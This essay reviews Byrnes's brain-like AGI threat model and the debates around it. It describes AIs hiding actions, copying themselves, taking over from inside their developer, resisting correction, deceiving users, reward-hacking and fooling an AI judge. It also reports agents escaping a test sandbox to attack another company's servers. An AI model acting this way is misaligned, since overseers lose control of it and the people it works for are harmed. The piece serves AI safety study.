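RL researchers already use what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train an agent and see what it does. If they don't like the result, they turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For example, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners scored points by spinning in circles while on fire. To fix this, the researchers could reward it for passing waypoints along the course, or delete the green blocks it was hitting for points.

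Byrnes expects the loop to fail once an AI, unlike the boat, is good enough at real-world planning to treat its programmers as one more thing that could go wrong. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an AI that expects its programmers to edit it may hide what it is doing, gather resources and copy itself to other computers. Until then, he expects demonstrations to get more impressive and profits to rise whether or not anyone makes progress on alignment. So developers can learn little from the loop's past success about when it will stop working.

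Byrnes thinks the change could be sudden, because people tend not to launch coups until they are fairly confident of winning. But many coups fail. An AI that overrated its abilities would act too early and get caught, and its developers would learn from it. For the change to come without warning, the AI has to become good at judging its chances before it makes a clumsy attempt.

### Accidents, factions and takeover from inside

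This sudden failure is hard to reconcile with the worsening accidents described in the 2021 post. Commenters raised the problem at the time. One argued that early systems would be too stupid to cause anything more alarming than a self-driving car crash, while later ones would be smart enough to wait. The commenter also thought even a slow takeoff would take less than a decade. Byrnes changed the post to say "some number of years" and explained that he had only meant even twenty years might not be enough.

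Another commenter pictured an AI that escapes unnoticed and spends years on the internet gaining power. Byrnes replied that it might need a supercomputer, know only one way to break into one, and leave traces. Improving itself could also be slow, if the first version took two years to train and the next took eighteen months. He added that the disagreement didn't affect any decision, since people should do the same research either way. That may be true of research, but a government that plans to wait for a warning should care a great deal whether one will come. In 2026 AI agents acted outside their developers' control in incidents that fell short of catastrophe, which is some evidence that smaller accidents come first.

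The commenter who doubted the accidents also expected the world's AIs to be fairly similar. Byrnes thought people would try many different designs until they had an aligned AGI, and would then copy it. The commenter was about 80% confident that things would go well if at least one AI faction shared human values, because the factions would probably compromise rather than fight.

Byrnes was not confident either way about whether AGIs would compromise with each other. One argument that they would is that AIs could merge their utility functions, but the AGI in his threat model doesn't have one. Checking each other's code might not help, because the code is hard to understand and a hidden backup could break the deal later. When a reader of the 2026 post suggested that cooperative agents might shut out the ruthless ones, Byrnes replied that he expected every ASI to be ruthless, and that a smart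 one would cooperate for as long as doing so benefited it.

In the most useful of the 2021 comments, the commenter suggested that an AI might take over from inside the institution that built it, without ever escaping. It could be charming and well behaved, and the institution could come to rely on its advice until it was "the power behind the throne". Byrnes agreed that a misaligned AGI on a good supercomputer would have every reason to stay there, and also every reason to copy itself elsewhere. If it stayed, security researchers would have no break-in to trace.

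### Two assessments and a research plan

The Alignment Newsletter, which Shah created, included a summary of Byrnes's post and an opinion that described this as "a good threat model to be thinking about". The main reason given was that the post offered a fairly concrete picture of the AGI and a plausible story of how people would build it and how it would cause problems. The opinion also included disagreements on some details and a request for more work on how plausible the scenario was.

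DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* sorts threat models by technical cause and by route to catastrophe. It has no entry for Byrnes's post, which would fit best in the category where faulty rewards and wrongly learned goals both lead to power-seeking, alongside Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Like Byrnes, Carlsmith makes six claims, but he gives each a probability and arrives at a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he would raise by a couple of percentage points to cover other scenarios. The reviewers complain that Carlsmith doesn't explain how anyone would come to build such systems. Byrnes explains this at length but gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell which of his assumptions he doubts most.

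The day after publishing the post, Byrnes shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum as *A case for AGI safety research far in advance* (2021). He wants urgent research even if AGI is a century away, because some measures get harder with time, such as an agreement to avoid one line of research in favor of another. Others, such as working out the basic concepts or building a scientific consensus, can't be rushed.

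He also wants researchers to make plans for aligning, controlling, inspecting and testing this design. In the comments he sketched one possibility, an AGI that does nothing when every action looks bad, instead of choosing the least bad one. It would need to recognize every catastrophic action as bad and still be capable enough to help with alignment research.

Byrnes recommends studying the human neocortex as a prototype of the learning algorithm, especially how rewards change the value function. Spreading some of the findings could be dangerous, but he thinks researchers can manage that risk.

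## From the 2022 series to the dispute over language models

Between January and May 2022, Byrnes expanded the threat model into a 15-part series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he revised in January and June 2026. In 2021 he had said that human intelligence works more or less like his diagram. The series explains which part of the brain does which job, and what this implies for building an AGI on the same learning and planning principles.

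### The four boxes in the brain

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. A part learns from scratch if it is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only by learning. By this definition, a neural network that starts from random weights learns from scratch, and so does a blank flash drive. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second chapter, puts over 90% of the human brain in the first group, which Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex and striatum, which make up about 80% of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10%. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, whose circuits come from the genome and work from birth.

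| Part of the 2021 agent | Rough counterpart in the brain | Source of its contents |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Cortex, including the hippocampus | Learning to predict the senses |
| Planner | Cortex, especially the frontal areas | Learning from rewards |
| Value function | Striatum, with parts of the amygdala and prefrontal cortex | Learning from rewards |
| Reward function | Hypothalamus and brainstem | The genome |

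The value function is more complex than in 2021. Besides an overall score for each thought, the brain learns separate predictions of reactions such as salivating or flinching.

The two subsystems need to process sensory input separately. A mouse runs when a dark blob expands overhead, because the blob is often a diving bird. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognize such blobs, but genes can't specify in advance which neurons will do it, so they can't connect those neurons to an escape reflex. The brainstem therefore has its own crude bird detector, which connects directly to a running-away circuit. Programmers would face the same difficulty as the genome. If they want an AGI to cure Alzheimer's, "curing Alzheimer's" will be an unlabeled concept somewhere in a huge learned structure, and their reward code can't simply refer to it.

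Byrnes's evidence that the cortex learns from scratch is suggestive. If he is right, everything useful a newborn does must come from other parts of the brain. He cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But studies of babies are hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, or stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights. Babies also learn quickly, and by three months they have been awake for about four million seconds, so what they can do at that age may be learned.

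He also believes that every area of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. A single learning algorithm with different inputs would explain how similar tissue comes to handle vision, language and planning in adults. In the third chapter, *Two subsystems*, he notes that the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, takes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees and 22% in frogs. This suggests that flexible intelligence needs a lot of such tissue, but it doesn't show that the tissue starts out blank.

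Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that the cortex contains innate modules for particular tasks. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", in which a baby starts with a network that evolution has already partly trained. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in 2019 that most animal behavior comes from wiring encoded in the genome rather than from clever learning. Byrnes agrees that much behavior is innate but locates it in the Steering Subsystem. If his opponents are right, engineers have more to copy and brain-like AGI is probably further away. Such an AGI would still need a reward function, so the alignment problem would remain.

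### Why its motives would not be human

Byrnes traces every human motive, including the love of justice, to the Steering Subsystem. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and others that orchestrate aggression. He adds that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would produce random moves forever and never start fighting for justice.

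An AGI would need some built-in drives to become intelligent, probably including curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to human speech. Byrnes doesn't think it would need sympathy, guilt or love. His evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who can master science, carry out elaborate plans and correctly answer questions about ethics without caring about the answers. Since nobody knows how the brain produces kindness, and a capable AGI doesn't require it, he expects researchers to leave it out. They would write simple drives that no animal has ever had, such as a drive to invent a better solar cell.

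Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain-research company Numenta, has a picture of the brain similar to Byrnes's but thinks the risk is small. As Byrnes paraphrases him, a cortex by itself has no goals and is no more dangerous than a map on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. That reply answers Hawkins, but it doesn't show that an AGI's drives must resemble ours to be safe. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". This seems a reasonable hope for a system whose developers can test it before each release, but it is harder to rely on when the system keeps learning in situations they never tested.

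Byrnes presents all this as a threat model and doesn't want anyone to carry it out. He thinks people should stop making such systems more powerful until someone has a much better plan for making them friendly. He counts the brain-focused AGI work at Astera, his own employer, among the dangerous efforts. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines that attempts to pause AI have failed, someone has already built a brain-like AGI, and other groups are at most a year or two behind. The programmers ask him what code to write, and he sketches two possible answers.

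### Setting desires directly, or borrowing human ones

One approach is to set the AGI's desires directly. In a version Byrnes described in 2023, programmers show the AGI examples of human flourishing, find the internal variables that represent the idea, and make the value function rate them highly. This avoids defining flourishing in code. However, the world model may contain millions of unlabeled entries, many of them hard to describe in words, and they keep changing as the AGI learns. A company that paused its AGI to inspect them might lose to a competitor that didn't. By 2026 he had become much more pessimistic about this approach.

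Byrnes now prefers a reward function modeled on human social instincts, with two main ingredients. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the friend is thinking about you, and over time it produces pride in being honest or helpful. He would leave out people's urge to pick fights and the pleasure they take in their enemies' suffering.

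Sympathy alone could be disastrous, because an AGI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AGI respect what people want for themselves. But Byrnes worries that approval keeps people honest only while they might get caught. When he feels tempted to lie, he pictures being found out and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, which would put it in the same position as the agent in the invented lying example, which was penalized only for getting caught.

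Byrnes argues both sides of this in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist points out that people care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, though nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. The pessimist answers that people with unchecked power often do behave badly. Another problem is whom the AGI would sympathize with. It might care as little about humans as most people care about bacteria, or spend its resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

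Both rewards depend on what the AGI is thinking, whereas most RL reward functions depend only on what an agent does and what happens as a result. In 2025 Byrnes called for a field of reward function design, a subject he had already considered neglected in 2021. He wants dozens of ideas beyond the few that exist, which include rewards for curiosity, extra rewards for progress towards a goal, and methods that infer a person's goals from behavior.

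### Experience as the teacher

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, proposed something closer to ordinary RL in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI is running out of useful human data and should learn mainly from its own long experience, with rewards from measurable results such as exam scores or carbon dioxide levels. If a user asked for help getting fit, for example, a neural network would turn the request into rewards based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback would correct the network. Silver and Sutton think people could fix a bad reward gradually. An AI making paperclips would get a different reward once people became concerned, well before it used up the Earth's resources.

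Byrnes replied that the proposal has "an unsolved technical alignment problem". If the user's satisfaction is the final measure, the agent can score well by deceiving or threatening the user. If the agent already cares about something else, it has a reason to stop people from correcting it. Silver and Sutton's method could work well for an AI fitness coach that doesn't understand it is being corrected. But their paperclip example assumes that an AI able to use up the planet's resources would let people change its reward. By 2026 Silver was pursuing this kind of AI at Ineffable Intelligence and Sutton at Oak Lab.

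Zador reached a more hopeful conclusion about built-in motives in *What AI can learn from hunger*, published in The Transmitter in October 2026. He begins with an incident from that July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their supposedly sealed environments. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack lasting several days on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then carried on after another agent urged it to. Zador says the agents knew the attack was wrong but didn't care. By "know" he means that a system represents a fact internally, and by "care" that the fact changes what the system does. He thinks AI safety should learn from animals, in which "a small set of wants" durably controls a much larger mind.

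The comparison supports Byrnes's view that intelligence doesn't by itself produce good motives. But hunger is an easy desire to build, because the body can measure its own energy stores, and nobody has a comparable sensor for unauthorized harm. Hunger can also keep motivating people without serving its biological purpose, as when they drink diet soda.

The neuroscience is disputed too. Gambarotto (2026), in *Heterarchy in the Brain*, argues that control in the brain has no fixed ranking and shifts with practice, urgency and the phase of a task. This is more of a problem for Zador than for Byrnes, who mainly claims that motives originate in the Steering Subsystem, which can be true even if one motive loses to another.

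### What imitation gives a language model

Byrnes argues that RL agents tend to be ruthless, but that language models usually behave decently because most of their abilities come from imitative learning, which turns a model's predictions of human text into its own words. He calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A woman who overhears a stranger lying learns something about the stranger, but she copies him only if she has some reason to. A language model, however, picks up the behavior along with the knowledge, so it can acquire ordinary human decency without anyone defining decency in a reward function.

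In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that imitation makes language models safer but also prevents them from figuring things out far beyond what humans already know, as human societies have done. An AGI that learned by RL and planning could make such discoveries but would lack the safety benefit of imitation, so he thinks the good behavior of language models is little evidence of how such an AGI would behave.

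But developers also train language models with RL, often by rewarding answers that a program can check. In July 2026 Byrnes maintained that this explained only a small part of why a model says one thing rather than another, though he thought it probably made models somewhat more ruthless. A common version of this training penalizes a model for moving away from what it learned by imitation. In the ideal case, the result is:

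π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the model gave an output y before RL, and π(y) is the probability afterwards. The reward is r(y), β (beta) is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that before RL, a model has a 1% chance of attempting a programming task honestly, which always earns a reward of 0.5, and a 0.01% chance of cheating in a way that always earns 1. If β is 0.2, honest work is about eight times as likely as cheating after RL. If β is 0.1, cheating is about one and a half times as likely as honest work.

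The model started with the same human habits in both cases, but the heavier RL overcame them. Byrnes's distinction between language models and RL agents is therefore a matter of degree, and developers can move gradually from one to the other without inventing a new kind of AI. The more they rely on RL, the more his warnings apply to language models.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Two mathematical results soon put Byrnes's claim about the limits of imitation to a hard test. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution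 of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026).

Humans contributed to the work on both Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. In *anaguma's Shortform*, the forum user anaguma relayed the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's account that he and Alpöge had spent a year on Navier–Stokes with AI help. Buckmaster worried that OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions with its coding tool. OpenAI denies having seen their unpublished work. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

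Still, generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so language models can clearly go beyond what humans know. If imitation was mainly responsible for the proofs, it can take models much further than Byrnes suggested. If RL was, he was wrong to treat it as a small part of what makes these models capable, and their good behavior becomes better evidence about systems trained by RL.

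Byrnes could defend a narrower claim, that language models can't keep building new concepts on top of one another for years, as a scientific community does. Mathematics is also unusually favorable to AI, because a computer can check every step. His own example of what AI couldn't do in early 2026 was to found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, and no program can check a business plan line by line. But this defense would be a large concession, because proving the Riemann hypothesis was once a standard example of a task that would need real originality.

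### Whether language models get there first

The best argument that language models will reach AGI first is that they already exist and improve quickly, while brain-like AGI depends on a discovery nobody has made. Developers can gradually add memory, planning and frequent retraining to a model, and the models can help with the research. Byrnes's main reply is that the brain may use the single best algorithm for figuring things out. He compares it to the fast Fourier transform, a signal-analysis method that people have invented independently several times. He admits this isn't a strong argument. Even if he is right about the algorithm, language models might reach AGI without it and then discover it themselves.

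Their alignment methods might carry over as well. A language model already captures fairly well what people mean by honesty, so it could be part of an RL agent's reward function, reading the agent's plans and penalizing dishonest ones. Byrnes expects the agent to learn to fool the language model. He cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The opponent used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation but won more than 97% of its games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders. An AGI might also invent concepts that the language model had never encountered. Byrnes compares this to asking a model trained only on text from before 1930 about the ethics of social media.

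KataGo's opponent could practice against a program that never changed, whereas developers could keep updating their judge, give it access to the agent's internal workings and limit the agent's attempts. One reader suggested keeping the judge at least as capable as the agent. That would make cheating harder, but it assumes that a more capable judge is harder to fool, and KataGo lost to an opponent that wasn't good at Go.

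In the January 2026 revision of *Two subsystems*, Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI "between 5 and 25 years from now", though he allows that it could take more or less time. He thinks researchers could plausibly work out the Learning Subsystem within a decade or two. They might need only a couple of tries to get right the few drives an AGI needs to become intelligent, and he expects scaling and debugging to add a couple of years.

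On 4 December 2026, two weeks after the Riemann proof, Byrnes wrote in *My AGI safety research* (2026) that his main threat model had not changed since 2019. He still believes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm centered on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models. He copied the summary, with minor updates, from his previous year's review.
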